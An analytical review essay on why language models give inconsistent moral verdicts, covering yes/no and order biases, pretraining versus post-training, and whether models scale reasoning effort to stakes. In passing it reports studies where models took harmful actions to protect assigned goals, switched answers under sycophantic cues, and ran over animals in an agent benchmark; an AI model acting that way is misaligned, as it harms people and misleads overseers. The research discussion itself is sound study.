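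The free-text decisions closely matched the ratings. For each configuration, Huang calculated the correlation across dilemmas between the stances in the two. The median over the 21 configurations was 0.87, with a range from 0.77 to 0.94. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off reached 0.84, even though its yes-or-no answers had the largest bias in the study. The free-text decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 with *z*, so yes-or-no questions can recover much of the stance if researchers ask them in both directions and both orders.

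A high correlation does not mean that the methods always give the same verdict. If a model favoured the cost-benefit course a little more in free text on every dilemma, the correlation could stay as high while some close cases changed sides. The open questions also do not test the reversal, so they cannot show whether the word "oppose" affects a judgment. They do show that a model can have a fairly stable ordering of dilemmas even when its yes-or-no answers contradict each other.

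*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes conflicting findings from value surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became close to random after they corrected for answer order and labels, whereas Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects when models could answer freely. Some apparent opinions may therefore be little more than bias from the answer format. That is not true of the stances in Huang's study, which differ widely between dilemmas and agree across methods. But those dilemmas offer two well-defined courses of action, unlike many survey questions.

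### How much is left for a theory of moral judgment?

Part of the apparent moral inconsistency can be explained without a theory of moral reasoning. Haiku 4.5 answers "no" to both questions when "yes" is printed first, but becomes nearly consistent when "no" is printed first. To explain this, we need to know why the model favours certain words and positions, which might have nothing to do with ethics. The model has not switched from following a rule to calculating outcomes.

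The format of a question can change a model's answers on non-moral topics. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal documents, such as whether a sentence was a definition. On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time when the prompt named both options, but endorsed that option only 37% of the time when it had to answer yes or no.

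Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" in English whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, but the published counts do not support this for the reversed question. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means choosing the first option, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often models had chosen the second. Calculating *b* from the "agree" and "disagree" questions instead gives between +0.20 and +0.30 for four of the models, a lean towards "yes", and about −0.02 for GPT-4o. The format clearly matters in these tasks, but the models have no general lean towards "no".

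Reversing the answer words could also show how much of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues measured comes from a bias towards the word "no". Their stories would need extra versions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" A model biased towards inaction would then answer "yes", while one biased towards the word "no" would answer "no", which now means intervening.

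Huang's estimates have several weaknesses. Models may have seen the dilemmas in training, because they are well known and 19 of the 20 use the exact text of earlier studies. Each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas, and collecting more answers to the same dilemmas would not show how a model would respond to others. In simulations, the study's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time, which matters for the smallest effects but matters little for one as large as −0.70.

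The figures for Sonnet 4.5 need particular care because only 43% of the planned sets of yes-or-no answers were complete. Many replies contained no usable answer, far more often when "no" came first, so the division between word and position is less certain than the overall contrast. The comparison with letters covers only 11 dilemmas for this model.

A model's biases can also change while its name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect fell by about half, but its yes-no contrast remained at −0.27.

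A model's stated judgment may not predict what it does, even when that judgment is stable. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), models facing the same conflict took the harmful option more often when they could act by sending a command to a software tool than when they had to state a choice between two given answers.

Huang changed only the question, so his results cannot explain why so many verdicts flipped when van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold stories from another point of view. Chance and a bias towards certain verdicts may account for some of those flips, but a fixed preference for a word or position would affect both versions equally. For the other flips, some feature of the retelling must have changed how the model assessed the case, or at least have been enough to change the verdict in a close one.

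## How much of the inconsistency does training explain?

Training might explain why a model would favour the word "no" or the last option on a list, since the model acquired its preferences among words during training. Nothing in a moral dilemma explains these biases. If a computational-level analysis of training can explain the inconsistency, we should expect a system well adapted to its training to give contradictory moral answers.

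### Why a text predictor leans towards common answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) develops this analysis for pretraining. It compares language models to animals whose abilities reflect the problems they had to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds and must find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies less on stored seeds. A language model is trained to predict internet text, so its performance should depend on how common words and tasks are in that text.

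Their argument uses Bayes' rule. If *x* is the text so far and *y* is a possible continuation, then

*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *y*) × *P*(*y*).

The first term on the right measures how well the continuation fits the prompt, and the second measures how common the continuation is in general. When only one answer fits, as in counting, the first term should be zero for all the others, and *P*(*y*) should make no difference. But a trained model only roughly estimates the first term, so it gives some weight to several answers, and *P*(*y*) then pulls it towards the common ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it calculated the two terms separately, not that it does so.

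GPT-4 tends to be more accurate when the correct answer is more probable text. This explains why it counted lists of 30 letters so much more accurately than lists of 29 (97% against 17%), although the shorter list should be slightly easier. For lists of 1 to 100 characters, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with how often the correct number appears in a large sample of web text, and 0.76 with the size of the number. GPT-4 also decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. Many of its errors replaced improbable words with more probable ones. For example, it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

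Models newer than GPT-4 do much better on such tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. The frequency of a task can also affect how much reasoning a model does, even when it barely affects accuracy. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, it was right 100% of the time. With second letters, a rare task, it was right 99.9% of the time but used far more reasoning tokens.

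Models from 2026 still count some lists better than others. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning off, could count about 370 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only 42 when section signs (§) did. This fits the theory, because lists with commas are far more common, although how the model divides the text into tokens may also matter.

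A model can give a wrong count even when it has the information needed to give the right one. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-32B was right 25% of the time or less at some odd list lengths, but a simple formula applied to its internal activity recovered the correct count at least 75% of the time at every length. Similarly, a model can have a stable moral stance and still answer "no" to both a question and its reverse.

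### The same calculation for yes and no

Consider the doctor whose patient asks for help to die. Suppose the details of the case favour helping by 3 to 1, so that a model with no preference between answer words would say yes to "Do you approve of the doctor helping?" 75% of the time. Suppose also that the model has a prior of 4 to 1 for "no", meaning that it favours "no" by that much before taking the case into account. Multiplying the odds gives

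odds of "no" = 4 × 1/3 = 4/3,

which is a probability of 4/7, or 57%.

Now reverse the question to "Do you oppose the doctor helping?" The same evidence supports "no" by 3 to 1, so

odds of "no" = 4 × 3 = 12,

which is a probability of 12/13, or 92%. The model will usually answer "no" to both questions, so it advises against helping in the first case and in favour in the second. If it always chooses the more probable word, it will contradict itself every time. The evidence and the prior are the same in both cases, but they oppose each other in the first question and reinforce each other in the second.

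The answer flips only if the prior is stronger than the evidence, so the bias should appear mainly in close cases, as Huang found. The calculation is a version of the formula Huang fitted to his data, with the logarithm of the evidence odds as the stance and the logarithm of the prior odds as the offset.

The prior of 4 to 1 is an assumption, however, and the calculation gives the same result wherever the prior comes from. If it comes from word frequencies in ordinary text, a model that has only been pretrained should have it too.

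### The base model did not have the bias

Cheung and colleagues tested the effect of training in their Study 4. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had omission and yes-no biases, but the base model, which had only been pretrained, did not. They also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, and Dolan reports that it lacked the biases too.

All three versions were pretrained on the same text, so word frequencies in that text cannot by themselves explain why only one version had the biases. Further training does not always produce them, since Centaur was trained further and did not have them. The biases most likely come from something specific to how Meta turned the model into an assistant.

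A failure to understand the dilemmas would not explain why the base model lacked a yes-no bias, though such a failure is possible because base models are not trained to follow instructions. A model that learned nothing from the case would have evidence odds of 1 to 1, so a prior of 4 to 1 for "no" would make it answer "no" to both questions 80% of the time. Failing to understand should therefore make a bias from text frequency more visible. A failure to understand could better explain a lack of omission bias, because a model has to understand a story to know which option means doing nothing.

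McCoy and colleagues analysed only pretraining and left later training for future work. They conjectured that pretraining matters more because it lasts much longer. Study 4 suggests otherwise for the yes-no bias, but it covers only one family of models from 2024 and does not show which part of post-training was responsible.

Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of responses are not enough to detect such biases. One rater may find "no" a sensible answer to "Do you approve?", and another may find "no" a sensible answer to "Do you oppose?" Neither rater sees both answers, so neither can penalise the contradiction.

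Ratings could also create the prior. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for highly rated answers and penalise it for moving far from its original probabilities, π₀. The best solution is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where *r* is the reward for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If "no" earns β × log 4 more than "yes" whatever the question, training multiplies the odds of "no" by four. This gives the same 57% and 92% as before, but the prior now comes from ratings instead of text.

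Raters may prefer "no" because they like cautious answers, which could also explain why some models refuse to give advice on trolley problems. But caution does not explain the largest bias that Huang measured, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not lean towards the negative verdict when letters replaced the words. To produce that bias, training would have to favour the word itself, perhaps because the model learned from many examples in which a good answer began with "no".

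Braun reported a general pull towards "no" in questions about legal documents, which would suggest that the bias is not specific to moral caution. In English, a yes-or-no format increased the number of answers against the first option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, but the reversed questions do not support a general preference for the word "no". The bias also varied with language. GPT-4o was as consistent in German as in English but leaned towards "yes" in Polish, with a contrast of +0.32 on Huang's measure. The tasks also differed between languages, so language may not be the only cause. Braun tested no base models, so his results cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

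Models differ in their response-form biases, which also counts against text frequency as the main cause. Companies pretrain their models on much of the same web text, which should push the models in similar directions, whereas their post-training can differ a good deal. But this does not show that post-training explains any particular bias. If a theorist can attribute a lean towards "no" to one company's ratings and a lean towards "yes" to another's, the explanation would fit any result. A test of the explanation would measure how post-training rewards each word and use that to predict the bias.

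### Other habits that appear after pretraining

Post-training can make models more sensitive to irrelevant cues on other topics too. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave multiple-choice questions to the base and chat versions of five small models. Some prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user believed the answer was C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer with it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B made this switch 11 times and the chat version about 5,950 times. In three of the other four families, the base model switched at most 4% as often as the chat model.

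A base model that knew fewer answers had fewer chances to switch, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Qwen 2.5 was the exception. Its base version switched 5,580 times, more often than its chat version. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, although they could not test it. If they are right, a base model can acquire a chat model's biases from its pretraining text, and comparing base and chat versions will not always show where a bias originated.

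In at least one case, post-training seems to create a preference that text frequency alone would not predict. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which numbers models choose from a range such as 1 to 30. Tuned models avoided round numbers, but base models did not, even though round numbers are common in text.

### Does "planted in pretraining" contradict this?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan is a large collection of short tasks. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave twelve fine-tuned models.

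They then measured 32 cognitive biases in each model, including the framing effect and a preference for the status quo. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and compares the answers to a neutral prompt with those to one designed to trigger the bias. If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, models that shared a dataset should have similar scores, whereas if they came from pretraining, models that shared a base model should.

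The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning dataset. Itzhak and colleagues used a silhouette score, which measures how much more the members of a group resemble one another than they resemble members of other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

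But the base models showed little bias on the tests for which Itzhak and colleagues report those models' scores. One of these tests measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. With valid arguments, T5's score went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. With invalid arguments, T5's score went from 0.03 to 0.39 and OLMo's from 0.00 to 0.53.

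The two studies answer different questions, so they do not conflict. Cheung and colleagues asked whether the biases were present before post-training. Itzhak and colleagues asked why fine-tuned models differ in their biases. Pretraining may determine how a model will respond to fine-tuning even if no bias appears before then. Itzhak and colleagues inferred from the fine-tuned models that pretraining had planted the bias; they did not observe it in the base models.

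Their evidence is also consistent with post-training mattering more in chat models. A silhouette score of 0.104 means that models with the same base were only loosely similar. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, though Llama 2 and Mistral are the same size. Most importantly, the fine-tuning in the main experiment used only example answers, whereas developers of chat models usually also train on ratings. If raters' preferences cause the lean towards "no", this experiment would have missed it. A better test would be to swap sets of ratings between base models and then ask moral questions in both directions.

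### When the story disappears

Training could explain framing effects that don't involve yes and no. People who write about a losing team often describe desperate gambles, so a text predictor may learn to gamble when a story is about losing. Payne (*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, 2025) tested five models or settings, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on original scenarios about gains or losses. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same expected value.

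In a championship game, the models made the safe choice 89% of the time when the score was tied, and the riskiest choice 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind with two minutes left. In a scenario about changing careers, the models did the opposite, choosing the safe option 87% of the time when facing losses and 42% when facing gains. In a scenario about a business merger, the wording made almost no difference. A fixed tendency to take risks to avoid losses should work in the same direction each time, so these results fit better with the models having learned which decisions go with which kinds of story.

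Translation also changed the models' choices. When a border dispute was described as a chance to gain territory, they chose to negotiate 68% of the time in English and 40% in French. This could be because English and French texts describe such disputes differently, but Payne did not examine the training data.

Some of these changes are not framing sensitivity, because the facts changed too. A coach whose team is far behind has a better reason to gamble than one whose team is level, so the championship result is only weak evidence that the models are irrational, although none of the options could make up the 15-point deficit.

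Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical symbols. Both models always said they were indifferent between the options, for gains and losses alike, and showed no framing effect even when Payne made them choose. He concludes that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios. But in its written reasoning, o3 treats value as a linear function of points, apparently because the problem defined it that way, and under that definition the options are equal. The experiment shows that the models can do the arithmetic, but not that they would ignore the difference between gains and losses if the problem left the value of each outcome open.

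The same test does not work for moral dilemmas, because replacing the doctor and the patient with symbols would remove both the wording that biases the model and the facts it needs to make a moral judgment.

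## Do language models save effort when the stakes are low?

Training could bias a model towards answering "no" without teaching it to save effort. A resource-rational explanation also requires that the errors come from saving effort when a mistake would matter little, as when people follow a rule until the stakes pass a threshold. This can be true of a language model only if it can put more effort into some cases than others and something has given it an incentive to do so.

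### What a model can spend

A language model does nearly the same amount of computation for every token. The text passes through a fixed number of layers, whether the question is about a parking dispute or a dying patient. The amount grows somewhat with the length of the text, because the model has more earlier tokens to draw on. Some models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, use only part of their network for each token, but that part is always the same size. A model that has to answer yes or no at once therefore cannot save computation on an unimportant question, even if it uses a cruder procedure internally.

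The number of tokens can vary much more. A reasoning model can write ten tokens or ten thousand before it answers, and an agent, which carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results, can take few steps or many. An agent that reasons less can also end up taking more steps. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the effort settings that developers offer to users. On tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna solved at every setting, the agent called the model 21.5 times on average with reasoning off and 5.4 times with reasoning on low. Turning reasoning off made the work 4.6 times as expensive, so counting only reasoning tokens would have made the more expensive setting look cheaper.

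Models also have a limited number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If this capacity is scarce, training should use it on cases that are common or contribute a lot to the total error, and leave rough rules for the rest. This would save capacity, but the saving would happen during training, before anyone asks the model a question. It would depend on how often a kind of case appears in training and how heavily its errors are weighted, and only indirectly on the stakes in the scenario. A model might therefore treat a rare decision about a patient's life more crudely than a common argument about household chores.

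### When training rewards saving

Developers can give a model a reason to save by penalising long reasoning. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a training method by De Sabbata and colleagues that does this explicitly. For a question *x* with right answer *y*, the reward for a piece of reasoning *z* is

*R* = log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*) − γ × length(*z*).

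The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.001, raising the probability from 50% to 90% gains log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59, enough to offset the penalty for about 588 tokens. Raising it from 90% to 95% offsets the penalty for only 54. Models trained this way wrote less on easier problems and more on harder ones.

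This reward looks much like the psychologists' objective of benefit minus cost, but it has no term for the stakes. A right answer about a parking space gets the same reward as a right answer about someone's life. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to save effort when reasoning adds little accuracy, regardless of the stakes. If developers counted one question as ten times as important, the improvement from 90% to 95% would justify about 540 tokens on that question. Human raters might take the stakes into account without being told to, by marking down a careless answer about medicine more than one about gardening, but this is a guess, and an explanation that relies on it needs evidence from the ratings.

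Commercial developers also penalise length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, which DeepSeek trained with different length penalties. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the user requests effort as a number, and the penalty per token during training shrinks exponentially as that number rises. The total penalty has a cap, beyond which extra tokens add nothing to it. In both systems the penalty per token depends on the effort the user requests, not on what the model finds in the case, so a low setting should make the model briefer about everything, including matters of life and death.

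### Do models work harder on harder problems?

Some models adjust their work to the problem even though their developers rewarded only correct answers. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) studied this in *Are More Tokens Rational?* with a logic puzzle that works like a row of switches and a lamp. Two of the switches control the lamp by a known rule, such as "both must be on", and the model has to find that pair from a table of which switches were on in each trial and whether the lamp lit.

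A model can look for the right pair of switches by checking each pair against the table, or by going through the trials and crossing off every pair that a trial rules out. The first method requires keeping track of only one pair at a time, while the second requires keeping track of all the pairs that remain. There are 3 possible pairs with 3 switches and 120 with 16.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 puzzles and gave them to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. A separate model classified the strategy in each answer, and agreed with human labels 86% of the time on a test set of 100. The models mostly checked pairs when there were very few switches, and moved towards crossing off possibilities as the number grew. They did this much less when the rule was that exactly one of the two switches must be on, and the Qwen models hardly did it at all. Under that rule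 a single trial eliminates fewer pairs, so keeping a long list of possibilities is less worthwhile.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. Their best evidence is the effect of the rule, because a model that reacted only to the size of the puzzle would not show it. But size and the number of trials explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.16). The models also wrote more when there were more switches and trials, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off, since a program that mechanically wrote out its checks would do the same. To show that a model saved effort, one would have to compare how much text it wrote with how much the other strategy would have taken on the same puzzle. Hu and colleagues also raise the possibility that models write more because they cannot otherwise keep track of intermediate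 results.

It is well established that language models write more on harder problems. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental abilities, token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty across nearly all models. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave six kinds of reasoning task to two open-weight OpenAI models. In every task, the models wrote more on the items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. Changing the effort setting hardly affected this pattern, and on arithmetic it hardly affected the number of tokens. They infer that training fixed how the models distribute their effort.

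A fixed habit can still be resource-rational if training adapted it well to the problems the model meets, but other results suggest that the adaptation is rough. *OckBench* (2025) found that models often kept writing at great length on problems they rarely solve, although an agent that valued its effort would learn to give up. Sun and colleagues found that, on software tasks GPT-5.6-Sol solved at every effort setting, moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and nearly doubled the number of steps. Users who ask for high effort may want the extra checking, so this is not clearly irrational. It does suggest that the setting multiplies the work on easy and hard tasks alike, whereas in Hu and Wang's models it acted more like a limit that the models seldom reached.

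In *ReasonLab* (2026), models answering multiple-choice questions at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. If such a model answers carelessly, the token limit cannot be the reason. The model probably learned to stop early, and a resource-rational explanation has to include what made stopping early worthwhile.

In the most direct test, effort spent on one problem leaves less for the others. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, gave models six problems at once with a shared budget, set at either 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. They also ran each problem separately at several budgets to calculate how many problems the best division of the shared budget would have solved. With the 20% budget and no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 0.60 programming problems per set, compared with 1.88 under the best division.

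That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the best division uses hindsight about which problems the model can solve. But the models also spent their effort largely in the order in which the problems came, which is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, so the first was no easier or more valuable than the last. Yet when working without tools, all six main models were less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. Under the tight budget, they spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their text on the first problem, where an equal share would be 16.7%.

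These studies all vary difficulty, budget or effort, but none shows what a model does when two problems are equally hard and a mistake on one would do far more harm. For example, every problem in Wang and colleagues' sets is worth one point.

### Is order bias too expensive to remove?

A model that does not adjust its effort to the stakes might still have biases worth tolerating, if removing them takes too much computation. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that this is true of any model that reads in sequence. Their argument concerns attention, which lets a model draw on other tokens as it processes each one. They assume that attention weights are never negative and that at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one. They also assume that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and that the output depends on the tokens' positions as well as their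 content.

Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*. The "positional privilege" of position *j* is the total weight it receives from itself and everything after it,

Φ(*j*) = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ, summed over all *i* ≥ *j* and all layers.

Wu, Guo and Yiu claim that earlier positions in a text always have more privilege. For example, if each of three tokens in a one-layer model spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first position gets a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33. They derive three theorems. The first is that some input always exists whose answer changes when its parts are reversed. The second is that an irrelevant number mentioned before a question (an "anchor") always has some effect on the answer. The third is that averaging over every possible order of *n* items, which removes the effect of order exactly, takes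 *n*! runs of the model. They conclude that biased but efficient processing is resource-rational.

The claim about earlier positions does not follow from the assumptions. The proof cancels the attention that later tokens give to the two positions being compared, which is valid only if each position receives the same amount from them. Suppose the second token gives 0.1 of its attention to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third gives 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself. This satisfies the assumptions about attention, but the second position has a privilege of 1.7 and the first only 1.2. Real models can also favour late positions. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the last option.

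The first theorem can hold without that claim, because it establishes only that order matters for at least one input. This is already close to its assumption that output depends on position. The theorem does not show the size or direction of the effect, or whether it occurs in any moral question.

The proof of the theorem about anchors shows that information about the anchor reaches the model's internal state, but not that it reaches the answer, since later steps may discard it. Wu, Guo and Yiu estimate that a typical model's answer must carry at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor (a nat is a unit of information, like the bit), but a yes-or-no answer can carry at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

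Averaging over every order of *n* options takes *n*! runs, which is 120 for five options and more than 3.6 million for ten. But most of these moral tests offer only two options, so two runs, one with "yes" first and one with "no" first, remove the effect of order exactly. With more options, averaging over a random sample of orders comes close. By the paper's formula, 100 samples are enough to bring the typical error down to 0.05 even in the worst case. Software could also put the options into alphabetical order before the model sees them. This takes only one run, and the order in which the user listed the options would no longer matter, though the model might favour options that begin with A.

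So the theorems don't show that tolerating order bias in a two-option moral question is a good use of resources. Whether a second run is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the theorems don't take into account. They also cover little of the framing sensitivity found in moral judgments, because replacing "approve" with "oppose", or telling a story in the third person, doesn't change the order of anything. The anchoring theorem might apply to an irrelevant sentence in a story, if its proof worked. Wu, Guo and Yiu tested their predictions on how irrelevant numbers affect estimates, using models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and included no moral cases.

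### An experiment that raised the stakes

A 2024 study by Wu and colleagues (a different Wu) comes closest to testing the resource-rational prediction on moral judgments. They wrote two cases in which a simple rule competes with a more demanding way of judging, each with a low-stakes and a high-stakes version.

In the triage case, ten patients are waiting at an urgent care clinic, and the rule is to treat them in order of arrival. The first in line never has the most severe symptoms, so a doctor who weighs outcomes would treat someone else first. Symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. The property case adapts the story about painting a neighbour's house blue. The stranger now offers a man called Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors, and virtual bargaining again competes with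 the rule about property.

Two hundred people took part, 50 in each version. They rated how acceptable it was to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). They then said whom the doctor should ideally treat first, or how much of the money Hank should give each neighbour if he accepted. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B the same questions 50 times each. The table shows the average ratings, with low stakes before the arrow and high stakes after it.

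| Judgment | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: treat the first in line | 5.6 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 2.1 |
| Triage: treat someone else | 4.2 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 6.5 → 6.3 |
| Property: turn the stranger away | 6.4 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Property: accept the offer | 4.4 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 3.8 | 4.9 → 5.3 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

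People's ratings moved in the predicted direction on all four questions, and each change was statistically significant. Their other answers also changed when the stakes were high. More people chose a patient with severe symptoms, and a clear group wanted Hank to give away half the money, as a bargain between equals would suggest.

GPT-4's ratings changed significantly with the stakes on three of the four questions. But when asked whom to treat first, it always chose the first person in line, whether the stakes were high or low. This fits its ratings, since high stakes weakened its preference for the rule, but it still rated following the rule higher (6.5) than breaking it (4.8).

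GPT-3.5 showed no significant change, but its results are weak evidence because it often failed the comprehension questions and, in the triage case, gave a usable rating only 33% of the time for following the rule and 21% for breaking it. When asked whom to treat first, it always chose a patient with more severe symptoms when the stakes were high, but chose someone who was neither first in line nor the most severely ill when they were low. Mixtral preferred to break the queueing rule whatever the stakes, and always did so when asked to choose. Its only significant change was in the property case, where it became much more willing to accept the stranger's offer.

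### Can a verdict change without more effort?

Wu and colleagues inferred the strategy from the judgments, without measuring how long people thought or how much computation the models used. This inference works only if someone who used the same strategy throughout would give the same judgment in both versions, which is doubtful.

A doctor could use the same calculation in every case, weighing the benefit of treating a sicker patient first against the unfairness of letting that patient jump the queue. If the unfairness counts for 10, and the benefit counts for 3 when symptoms are mild and 30 when they are severe, the doctor will keep to the queue in the mild case and break it in the severe one. Wu and colleagues kept the relative difference between the first patient and the sickest one constant, but the same step on a severity scale can mean an hour of discomfort at one end and a death at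 the other.

The property case has a similar weakness. Both offers are well above what people on average ask for a blue front door, but virtual bargaining can still favour the larger one, because all ten neighbours have to agree. If Hank gives away half, each neighbour gets $2,500 in one version and $250,000 in the other. Suppose each neighbour has a 95% chance of accepting $2,500 and a 99.9% chance of accepting $250,000. The chance that all ten accept is then about 60% with the smaller offer and 99% with the larger. Someone who imagined the same negotiation with the same care both times should therefore be more comfortable accepting the $5 million.

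Threshold deontology, an older theory in ethics, also predicts the result. According to this theory, people should follow a moral rule until the consequences of doing so become bad enough. Someone who believes this will judge the two versions differently for moral reasons, whether or not judging them takes any effort.

GPT-4 could hardly have put more effort into the high-stakes cases. Wu and colleagues told the models to give each rating as a single number, and GPT-4 had no hidden reasoning stage. The low- and high-stakes prompts differed in only a few details, so the model did practically the same amount of computation for both. Its approval of treating someone else still rose from 3.4 at low stakes to 4.8 at high stakes, a shift that the theory attributes to extra effort in people. GPT-4 may have learned from human writing that urgent cases justify exceptions, or it may have given more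 weight to severe symptoms. If training had taught it to apply a rule in mild cases and weigh outcomes in serious ones, it would be changing strategy, but the change would save no computation when it answered.

Mixtral's results are another reason for caution. It had the largest change of any participant in the property case, in the direction virtual bargaining predicts. But when asked how Hank should share the money, it almost always gave the neighbours nothing, which they seem unlikely to accept in any negotiation.

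The statistical tests also support a narrower conclusion for the models than for people, because fifty answers from GPT-4 are repeated draws from one model reading one prompt, while fifty human answers come from different people. A significant difference shows that these two prompts got different answers, but not that other descriptions of the same cases would. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one wording. Since rewording alone can change a model's moral judgments, a change of half a point on a 7-point scale is weak evidence.

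### What newer models add

All three models date from 2023, and none is a good guide to systems that can write thousands of reasoning tokens before answering. Newer models are better subjects for this question because their effort can vary and researchers can measure it by counting those tokens. But no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest test of this is an experiment in the 2025 proposal by Levine and colleagues. It used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and included more stories about Hank. In the "hard" stories, he is offered a fortune for trivial damage, such as $1 million to replace one flower in a neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In the "easy" stories, he is offered next to nothing for serious damage, such as ten cents to pour concrete down the drains. Another 240 stories put an AI agent in a comparable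 position, such as deciding whether to open a colleague's restricted file to save a large grant.

Levine and colleagues tested three instructions for how the models should reason. When told to apply rules, the models used few tokens and were nearly always right on the easy stories but often wrong on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but used the most tokens. When told to pick whichever method made the best use of resources, they were highly accurate and used an intermediate number of tokens.

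This shows that language models face a trade-off between effort and accuracy and can manage it when told how, but not that they manage it on their own. The third instruction was to simulate a negotiation if "conditions are unusual AND stakes are moderate to high", and to apply a rule otherwise, which is the behavior the theory predicts. The stories also tie the stakes to the answer, since breaking the rule is right in every hard story and wrong in every easy one, by a standard that Levine and colleagues set themselves. A model that said yes whenever the sum was large and the damage small would answer every story correctly without simulating any negotiation.

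*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changes the stakes by adding a harm that breaking a rule would prevent, such as a "greater loss of life", and tests whether the model becomes more willing to break the rule. This is a useful test of whether models respond to consequences. But as with Wu and colleagues' patients, the added harm is itself a reason to judge differently, so a changed verdict doesn't show whether the model put in more effort.

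A language model's moral choice does not show how much reasoning went into it. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. DeepSeek V3.1 used 1,720 reasoning tokens per call and drove over 2.4% of the animals it met, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used 1,029 and drove over 38.7%. But across all the models, those that reasoned more did not spare a larger share of the animals.

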